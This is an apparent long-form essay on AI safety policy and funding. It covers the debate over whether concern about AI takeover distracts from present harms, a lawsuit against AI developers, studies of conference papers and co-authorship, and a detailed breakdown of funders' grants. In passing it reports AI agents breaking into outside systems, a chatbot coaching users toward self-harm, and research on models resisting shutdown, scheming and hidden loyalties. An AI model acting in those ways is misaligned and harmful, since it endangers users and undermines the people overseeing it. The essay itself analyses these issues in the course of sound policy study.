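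*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) calls on developers to speed up the development of AI that makes forecasts, checks facts and helps rivals negotiate. A good fact-checker could reduce the harm from obedient AI by helping citizens see through a government's propaganda. A good forecast could reduce the risk of takeover by warning officials before a dangerous system arrives, and an automated negotiator could reduce it by helping companies or countries agree not to race.

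Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speedup could matter if it meant a protective tool arrived before the danger it guards against. They add that one group can often build such a tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require everyone to agree. The tools still have to be trustworthy, and people have to use them. A government-owned fact-checker won't expose the government's lies, and conspirators can also use forecasts.

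### Joint policy without shared goals

People who disagree about which danger is worse can still support the same law, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Someone who fears dictators can support the ban because human soldiers are able to refuse an order, and someone who fears an AI takeover can support it because it keeps weapons out of an AI's control.

Brauner and Chan propose avoiding such weapons and requiring meaningful human oversight of critical decisions. They also want companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and studying its effects on society. Because a company can cut its safety budget when business is bad, they want much more public funding for researchers outside the companies.

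Price makes a more general case for a "joined-up approach". He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Price asked why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. Regulators will have to deal with both anyway, and decisions about today's AI may limit what people can do later.

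Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a rough comparison, he uses commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or a risk of around 1 in 10 million per flight. He thinks the acceptable risk from AI that could end the human species should be no higher. One objection is that this principle would forbid almost any activity that someone claimed had a tiny chance of causing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

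This is a good reason not to dismiss takeover, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend on it. The principle applies just as well to a permanent dictatorship. Price argues that limited time and money favor a joined-up approach because it reduces "the risk of inefficient specialisation". Two groups that never talk might build the same testing facility twice, but specialization is often efficient. An expert in constitutional law and an expert in neural networks may both achieve more by working in their own fields than by meeting to discuss a common agenda.

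### A lawsuit that combines the two

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) applies a California law against unfair business practices to the danger of a global catastrophe. The nonprofits cite recent cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and they quote the companies' own warnings. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

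The strategy is attractive because the plaintiffs can use an existing law and don't have to wait for a catastrophe to show that AI has done harm. They can then ask for an order that would also reduce future dangers. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying AI more capable than what they had on the day of the filing, and to ban AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

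Eight states similarly raised both dangers when they sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reports that the states want financial penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

The evidence of present harm may not be enough to justify the freeze on development that the nonprofits want. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of danger much stronger than their case that the law allows a court to halt a whole category of technology. A judge could refuse to freeze development but order the companies to keep their agents out of other people's computers. The suit would then do something about present harm but much less about takeover.

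A freeze would make a takeover by the companies' future models less likely and would deny those models to criminals. It would do little about a government that already had enough AI to watch its citizens. It would also apply only to the companies in the case, so a foreign developer could overtake them.

The nonprofits' lawsuit is meant to address both present and future harms. But *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits also say the threat from advanced AI has forced them to divert resources from other planned work.

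### When "it helps both" is not enough

Researchers have an incentive to say that a project helps with both dangers, because they can then apply to two kinds of funders. Even if the claim is true, it can still be a bad reason to fund the project. For example, an audit team that spends half its time on bias and half on escape may do both jobs worse than two specialized teams would.

A funder considering a project meant to reduce both dangers can ask whether it would deserve money for either aim alone. If so, any benefit to the other aim is extra. Otherwise, the project's combined effect per dollar has to exceed that of the best specialized project.

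Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 million of the best alignment research lowers the chance of a takeover by 10 in a million, and $1 million of the best work against coups lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by the same amount. A shared project that costs $1 million lowers each chance by 6 in a million. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the shared project is the better choice because its total reduction is 12 in a million rather than 10, even though each specialized project does more for its own aim. If the shared project lowered each chance by only 4 in a million, its total would be 8, and the funder should choose a specialized project.

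The answer also depends on how the funder compares the outcomes. If a dictatorship is half as bad as a takeover, the better version of the shared project scores 6 + 3 = 9, and alignment research scores higher. People who accept the same estimates may still disagree about shared projects if they disagree about how bad the two dangers are relative to each other.

By this test, work on detecting hidden loyalties looks strong, because it could plausibly deserve funding for either aim alone. Outside audits look best when their most expensive part is access that both kinds of tests need. Tools for public reasoning are harder to judge because their effect on either danger is uncertain. Work against election misinformation may well deserve funding because it protects elections, but the route from misinformation to takeover is too uncertain to justify much extra funding.

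## Experiments, trends and co-authorship: does one concern crowd out the other?

### The distraction argument

Many critics say that talk of AI takeover distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Their version has two premises:

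1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks. And it leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI.

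Both premises are empirical. For each of the four effects, we can ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think the argument usually fails to show that this talk caused the effect. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction for the almost eightfold growth in generative AI investment in one year, to $25.2 billion. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives have had it in their industries too, and they usually played risks down.

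Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that politicians have shifted their attention to future AI, since California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks. That example became weaker in 2025, when California and New York both enacted laws on the most advanced AI. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites those laws as part of a shift away from harms to the public and toward catastrophes. But a new law on catastrophes doesn't show that legislators gave up a law on bias to pass it, so single examples can't settle the matter for either side.

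Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some tradeoffs exist. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time cleaning training data, which a developer worried about takeover might consider useless. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.)

Even if the argument is right, a funder needs a further moral premise to decide what to do. Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the same institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". Someone who agrees with him could accept that talk of takeover distracts people and still think the distraction is worthwhile.

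### An experiment on public opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether alarming headlines make people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

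Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used real headlines but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

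Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3.

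If the distraction argument is right about individual opinion, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms. These are the changes relative to the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
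| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would meet that threshold by chance even if every effect were zero.

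Only one change in the table passes the test, and it is an increase in concern. The only sign of distraction is a 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly misses the threshold. This was the largest of the changes measured on the ten-point scale, so it would have mattered if it had held up, but it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in Study 3 thought AI more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential catastrophes.

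This is good evidence about what people think shortly after reading a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about research budgets, partly because a rating doesn't force anyone to choose. A participant can give both dangers a 9, but a foundation can't give the same $10 million to both. (Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, but their test of distraction uses the separate ratings.)

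The participants were also members of the public, not funders, journal editors or legislators. Years of coverage of AI takeover could change which bills a legislature has time to debate, even if no voter became less worried about bias. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

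Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers who called resilience the most neglected defense, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguishes individuals' opinions from the campaigns that influence policy, and thinks distraction hasn't happened in policy either. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

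Hoes and Gilardi's result also doesn't show whether attention to present harms reduces concern about takeover. One commentator suspects it does, because he thinks the fight over AI ethics made "safety" such an unpopular word in the Trump administration that officials became reluctant to listen to warnings about extinction. This is his impression, and he has no data for it.

### Two concerns that grew together

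Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on an online analysis from late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety camp. The analysis used five kinds of evidence to examine what had happened to concern about present harms after the spring of 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the statement on extinction risk put existential risk in the news.

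Policymakers showed little sign of distraction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

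Google searches for most AI ethics organizations and their leaders held steady or rose. The author also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "copyright" fell by about 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which the author admits is unrealistic. Searches for "copyright" are also a poor measure of concern about AI, since people look up the term for many other reasons.

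Prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and some faster. Foundations kept giving grants to organizations that work on those harms.

The fifth kind of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide and arguably gets too little attention beside climate change. This made the author less sure of the claim, sometimes made, that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting the public from habitat loss or overfishing. An air pollution expert whom the author cites doesn't blame climate change for the lack of attention. He thinks rich countries took up climate change after bringing air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

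The author considered each kind of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction argument. The evidence does count against the argument's most extreme form, in which attention to present harms collapses. But it can't exclude some crowding out, because both concerns could grow even if one slowed the other's growth.

In an invented example, suppose newspapers published 100 articles a month about present harms from AI before ChatGPT's release and 150 afterward. If they would have published 180 without talk of extinction, then that talk crowded out 30 articles a month, even though coverage grew by half. If they would have published only 120, it brought in 30 more. Newspaper archives would contain the same 150 articles a month in both cases, so counting them can't show which one happened.

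More recent data have the same problem but cover a longer period. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total. Together, the two fields grew from about 5% of all papers to about 12%, so safety's share grew while the share of papers about neither subject fell.

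The trend looks less favorable to ethics at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language. By 2025 ethics had fallen to 4.2% of their papers, while safety had reached 6.4%. Safety could be crowding out ethics, but ethics' share would also fall if the conferences grew faster than the number of people working on ethics.

Silva is more concerned about what safety research has left out as it has grown. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Research focused on race grew from 17 papers to 69, about as fast as ethics research as a whole, but more than half of it appeared at three ethics conferences where safety researchers rarely publish. The growth of safety research may not have hurt work on racial bias, but it has done very little to help it.

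Much safety research isn't specific to takeover, either. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training account for 72% of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Much of the rest could help against misuse as well as takeover. Using a broader definition, *Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 safety papers at top conferences in 2025, about 12% of the total, and the most common topic was "information hazards".

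Paper counts are also a poor guide to funding. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compared research on the moral status of robots with research on biased algorithms. The two subjects had similar levels of publication but very different funding and influence on policy. The paper acknowledges that even this difference does not show that attention to one subject displaced research on the other.

### Who writes papers with whom

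Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied the question by looking at whom researchers collaborate with. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords (pure safety), 2,959 matched only ethics keywords (pure ethics), and 609 matched both (mixed).

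Next they drew a network in which a line joins any two researchers who have written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They measured its *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of lines that join two researchers in the same group. That share was 83.1%, or about five in six.

That figure probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller labeled researchers by the keywords in their papers, so two people who have written only with each other will always get the same label, whatever they think about AI. The method therefore produces some homophily by itself. The two fields also overlap, since 51% of the researchers in the network had a mixed record.

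The results also depend on the keywords. "Interpretability" counts toward safety and "algorithmic audit" toward ethics, although both can involve finding out why a model made a decision. In an early test, the keyword search wrongly accepted 41% of unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics. The language model removed most of these mistakes, but the keywords still determined which papers counted as pure or mixed. When Silva reclassified the papers that appeared in both studies, 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers still counted as ethics, but only 27% of their safety papers still counted as safety. Most of the remaining safety papers were about the reliability of ordinary systems or machine learning in general.

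The safety group also combines research on both dangers, because its keywords include "AI misuse" and "AI weaponization", which are mostly harms from obedient AI. A biosecurity researcher who worries about terrorists and an alignment researcher who worries about takeover would both count as safety researchers, and a paper they wrote together would count as a collaboration within the safety group.

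Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the fields depend on very few people. They say in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these connections, but their detailed results are for authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they kept the same network but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific authors connect almost everyone in this network, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

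Their better evidence of a divide is the share of researcher pairs linked by a short chain of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how far AI safety and AI ethics papers engage with each other's field. They used a language model to assess more than 3,500 papers and checked some of the results themselves. About 95% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 32 rejected the other field's approach outright, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. The public quarrel between the two fields is therefore only a small part of the research literature.

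A lack of co-authorship between two fields doesn't show that they compete for resources. Heart surgeons and skin doctors rarely write papers together, but that doesn't tell us whether they compete for a hospital's budget. If anything, the separation fits Krakovna's impression that the two kinds of AI work draw on different people. Testing whether they compete for talent would require following researchers over time to see whether those who worked on bias moved to takeover risk when more jobs became available there.

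### A study of funders that could settle it

In both the experiment and the trends, concern about present harms held up while concern about takeover grew. The co-authorship data are consistent with this, since they suggest that the two fields mostly employ different people. Fear of takeover therefore does not seem to have pushed present harms off the agenda. It is still unclear whether present harms would have received more money without that fear, because none of these studies observed anyone dividing a fixed budget.

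A better study would compare, over time, foundations that started a program on AI takeover with similar foundations that didn't. Suppose both groups start out giving an average of $10 million a year to work on present harms, and three years later those without a takeover program give $12 million and those with one give $9 million. The program seems to have cost work on present harms $3 million a year, rather than the $1 million that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. If the foundations with a takeover program instead gave $13 million, the program may have attracted new money to both causes.

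The comparison would be misleading if the foundations that started takeover programs were already losing interest in present harms. Researchers could check by comparing the two groups' grants over several earlier years. They would also need records of rejected applications, since a foundation might give less to work on bias only because it received fewer good proposals. The same method could test the opposite effect by following foundations that first funded work on takeover and later added a program on present harms.

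The study should also trace where the money for takeover research came from. If a foundation paid for its new program by cutting malaria grants, work on present AI harms would have lost no funding.

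## Funding records: where the money goes

Funders publish enough about their grants to show who pays for each kind of work and which projects depend on the same donors, even without a study comparing foundations over time.

### The largest funders

A useful public list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from a website where donors pick AI safety projects to support. On November 1, 2026, it gave these figures for the largest funders:

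| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | Catastrophic risks, including those from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Defenses against biological and cyber attacks, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advising large donors, many of them on AI |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, the welfare of AI systems |
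| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Safety and governance work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly extinction risk from AI |

Seven smaller funders expect to give about $138 million between them. That brings the total for 2026 to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the $566 million for 2025. Neither total includes what AI companies spend on research by their own staff.

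The real growth is probably smaller, because Coefficient's two figures measure different things. The $409 million for 2025 is the sum of published grants from two of its funds, $324 million from one for AI and $85 million from one for catastrophic risks more broadly. The $1 billion is everything Coefficient is allocating to catastrophic risks in 2026, including risks that have little to do with AI. The 2025 figure may also be too low, since Coefficient doesn't publish every grant. It says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and training people for the field, which is more than the total of published grants from the whole AI fund.

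Several other figures are targets or guesses. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring material it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. The $250 million figure is Manifund's estimate.

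Some money also appears twice. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants and is listed separately in the bulletin. According to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis and Macroscopic are jointly offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, and both might count it. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture, which seems right because these examples are small compared with Coefficient's budget.

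Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and expects to supply about 54% in 2026. If its staff put a fifth of their budget into preventing AI-backed coups, they could change the balance of funding across the whole field even if no other funder changed its priorities.

### Freedom, fairness and takeover at one fund

None of these funders publishes separate budgets for harms from obedient AI and for takeover. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants mainly for Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, comes closest because since 2024 it has had special tracks for freedom and fairness alongside its Main Track.

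According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks*, people are free when they can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from the powerful, and a society is fair when morally arbitrary facts don't determine people's chances in life when this can be avoided. The fund asks Freedom Track applicants how to avoid concentrations of authority in governments, corporations and elsewhere, so the track seems to pay for work on stopping the president in the opening example.

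In 2025 the fund recommended grants of $34.33 million. Applicants could flag their applications for freedom, fairness or both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* divides the money by these flags:

| Application flagged for | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $18.91M | 55% |
| Both | $10.71M | 31% |
| Fairness only | $3.6M | 10% |
| Freedom only | $1.11M | 3% |

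The 45% figure may overstate how much of the money went to harms from obedient AI. An applicant loses nothing by ticking both boxes and might reach a more sympathetic evaluator, which may be why applications with two flags received so much more money than those with one.

The announcement also breaks the money down by the evaluators who recommended it, which gives a quite different split. Main Track evaluators recommended $14.97 million, Freedom Track evaluators $13.99 million and Fairness Track evaluators only $1.8 million. The other $3.58 million came from a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's views. Applications flagged for fairness, whether or not they were also flagged for freedom, received $14.31 million, so at least $12.5 million of that must have come from outside the Fairness Track.

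This can happen because every track evaluates every eligible application. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for an applicant, and the funder decides how far to trust each evaluator. A program then calculates the grants from these judgments. A track's total therefore grows if the funder trusts its evaluators more or if those evaluators see more good uses for money, even without more applications about freedom.

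In 2026 the Freedom Track became the largest track, recommending $31.22 million, according to Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected it to recommend $2–4 million. The Main Track recommended $13.49 million, the Fairness Track $8.02 million and the simulated evaluator $10.40 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and one of Coefficient's two main donors, had joined Tallinn as a funder and paid for $29.03 million of the $63.13 million total. His money explains only part of the increase, since Tallinn's $34.10 million alone exceeded the $14–28 million the fund had expected to spend on all three tracks.

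It would be wrong to read this as a sudden turn toward the dangers of obedient AI. The Freedom Track had also far exceeded its $2–4 million estimate in 2025, and the grants it recommended that year were largely ordinary AI safety grants. These were its five largest:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), best known for warning that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, received $1.56 million.
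- Principles of Intelligence, which brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, received $1.00 million.
- RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center received $749,000.
- ACS Research, the group in Prague that Jan Kulveit leads, received $689,000.
- The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and promotes regulation, received $584,000.

Only ACS Research is closely associated with a harm from obedient AI, because Kulveit led the paper on gradual disempowerment. ACS also works on alignment. Forethought, where Tom Davidson studies AI-backed coups, received just $6,000 from the Freedom Track and $103,000 from the fund in total. Forethought may have had enough money from other sources, but these are surprising priorities for a track about concentrated authority.

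These results would not surprise someone who expects a takeover, because nobody would be free if AI systems ruled over people, so preventing a takeover also protects freedom. The choice of evaluators probably mattered too. Two of the Main Track's evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which may be why the Main Track gave MIRI only $46,000 and the Freedom Track gave it so much. The Fairness Track's evaluators included Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics papers.

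The 2025 money also included about $9.7 million in pledges to match other people's donations. These pledges made up $1.39 million of the $1.61 million for MIRI. If those donations didn't arrive, the recipients wouldn't get the full amount.

### Money for AI's effects on society

Most money for present harms comes from foundations that aren't on Manifund's list. Ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Omidyar, have promised $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation, another member, lists the initiative's five priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. "Security" includes driverless cars and automated loan decisions, so it is much closer to consumer protection than to preventing a takeover.

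The $500 million promise averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of Coefficient's budget for catastrophic risks. Some of it will come from a shared fund and some from grants that each foundation makes on its own, so the total may include money that would have gone to similar work anyway. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for projects led by communities such as workers, students and artists. The call encourages applications from groups that have never thought of themselves as having a role in AI, so few alignment researchers would apply.

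The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. Its resilience program covers model safety, the effects of AI on young people, and defenses against biological and cyber attacks, which mostly concern misuse. It is also developing a separate program on AI's economic effects. Manifund's bulletin counts only AI safety funding, so it lists the foundation's 2025 giving as zero, although the foundation launched a $50 million fund for community nonprofits that year.

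OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the second round of that fund, which gave another $50 million to 163 organizations, including local newspapers, arts groups and services that help people with housing or disability benefits. Recipients can use any AI product or none. A local newspaper might use its grant to investigate a biased algorithm or to transcribe council meetings. The fund mainly aims to help communities benefit from AI, so counting all $100 million as spending to address harm would be a mistake.

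Governments also fund some of this research. Britain's AI Security Institute offers up to £200,000 per project for research on problems including cyberattacks, other misuse, and disruption if AI failed in hospitals, banks or power grids. It also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the US, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. These programs focus more on making AI systems secure and reliable than on AI's effects on wages or democracy.

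Public spending on AI's social effects is probably larger than a list of AI safety programs suggests. An economist who studies automation or a political scientist who studies propaganda can use an ordinary research grant without calling the work AI safety. Their work would be missing from Manifund's list even if it turned out to be useful against gradual disempowerment.

### Why nobody can give a reliable ratio

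A single ratio of funding for work on AI takeover to funding for work on harms from obedient AI would be useful. Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of grants that users can sort by cause, seems like the obvious source. *Announcing Trace* put the database's coverage at $2.8 billion in August 2026, and by November it had reached $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants.

However, an AI assigned most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. The database also contains guesses about funders that don't report their giving. For example, it itemizes only 9% of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million. It includes grants for animal welfare and other causes because they came with the records of funders that also support AI safety.

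The main problem, which better labels would not fix, is that donors often give money to an organization without saying what it is for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund labels almost all of its grants "general support". Based on recipients' websites, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that $28.2–30.6 million of the 2025 money went to AI, with most of the rest going to biosecurity and assorted other causes. The range is narrow because it is usually obvious whether an organization works on AI, but it is much harder to tell whether a think tank that does so is trying to prevent an AI takeover or a coup.

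In 2025 the fund recommended eight grants of at least $1 million, totaling $11.26 million. Three of them, totaling $3.75 million, went to groups concerned mainly with loss of control: MIRI, Principles of Intelligence and Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist being shut down. Another, worth $1.5 million, went to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can use them to build a biological weapon, a form of misuse that may or may not involve AI.

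The other four grants, worth $6 million, went to organizations with broader aims. The AI Futures Project forecasts how AI will develop. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the online forum LessWrong, where people discuss both dangers. RAND's center and the AI Policy Institute work on policy. The ratio depends heavily on how we count these four:

| Rule for counting | Takeover | Obedient AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
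| All four broad groups count toward takeover | $9.76M | $1.50M | 6.5 to 1 |
| The two policy groups count toward power concentration, the other two toward takeover | $7.10M | $4.16M | 1.7 to 1 |
| Each broad group counts half toward each danger | $6.76M | $4.50M | 1.5 to 1 |
| As in the row above, but DNA screening counts as biosecurity and not as AI | $6.76M | $3.00M | 2.3 to 1 |

All four rules are defensible, and the highest ratio they give is more than four times the lowest. Takeover gets more money in every row, but if all four broad groups counted toward obedient AI, that side would get twice as much as takeover.

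The same uncertainty involves far more money at Coefficient. Reclassifying a tenth of its $1 billion would shift $100 million from one side to the other, as much as Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. Any precise ratio for the whole field therefore depends mostly on how Coefficient's grants are labeled.

Macroscopic is the only funder in the first table that names misuse as a focus of its AI safety work, although the OpenAI Foundation's work on biological and cyber attacks serves much the same purpose. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, includes power concentration in its stated aims. It also covers loss of control and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behavior. If the fund divided its money equally among its six listed subjects and spent it over five years, power concentration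 would receive about €1.7 million a year. This is consistent with Hadshar's impression that only a few dozen people work on the problem.

### Who competes with whom

Krakovna's picture of two pies that don't overlap much still fits the donors at either end of the field. None of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI has an entry in Manifund's bulletin. These donors also attract different applicants, and a group of teachers and an interpretability laboratory would rarely apply to the same program officer. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for people to start new safety organizations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. That would exclude a proposal to audit hiring software for bias, but such a proposal would suit a civil rights foundation better anyway.

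By contrast, people who study coups and gradual disempowerment usually apply to the same funders as people who study takeover, because these harms could also be catastrophic. They also fill in the same forms. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026, imports applications from other safety funds and lets several donors split the cost of a project. Its first round was expected to give away about $45 million, some of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. A researcher who studies hidden loyalties might therefore compete with one who studies scheming for the same $300,000 from Tallinn.

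Money for takeover research probably takes little from work on biased hiring, which has other donors, so the usual complaint about crowding out may be about the wrong field. It could more easily take money from work on power concentration, which has few other donors. The records don't show that it does, and it could also have the opposite effect. Donors who came to AI safety because they feared a takeover are now paying for research on coups that might otherwise have had no donors.

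Some donors fund work on both harms from obedient AI and the risk of AI takeover. Coefficient offered $10–30 million in 2026 for projects on health and economic outcomes in a world transformed by AI, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $170,000 to a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University, all of it on the advice of Fairness Track evaluators. The Future of Life Institute pays for videos and other content about AI, with priorities that include the replacement of human workers, worsening harms, and loss of control. The institute's cofounder Anthony Aguirre also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which includes more than 50 organizations from technology, philanthropy, advocacy and research. Spending on one cause can leave a donor without money for the other, but so far these shared budgets are small compared with the separate ones.

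When a budget triples, a funder may also become limited more by staff than by money. Manifund counts about 75 full-time AI staff at Coefficient, or one for every $13 million Coefficient expects to give away. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its resilience team, or one for every $83 million. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited ones. Grantmakers who are short of staff may choose to make one large grant to an organization they know rather than ten small ones to people they don't. That favors alignment, which has more established organizations, even if nobody thinks coups are less important.

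Smaller funders are more willing to support newcomers, but they have much less to give. In 2026 a new program, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for its $1 million and funded 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each. Unknown researchers can be short of money even when famous ones have more than they need.

### Donors who own AI companies

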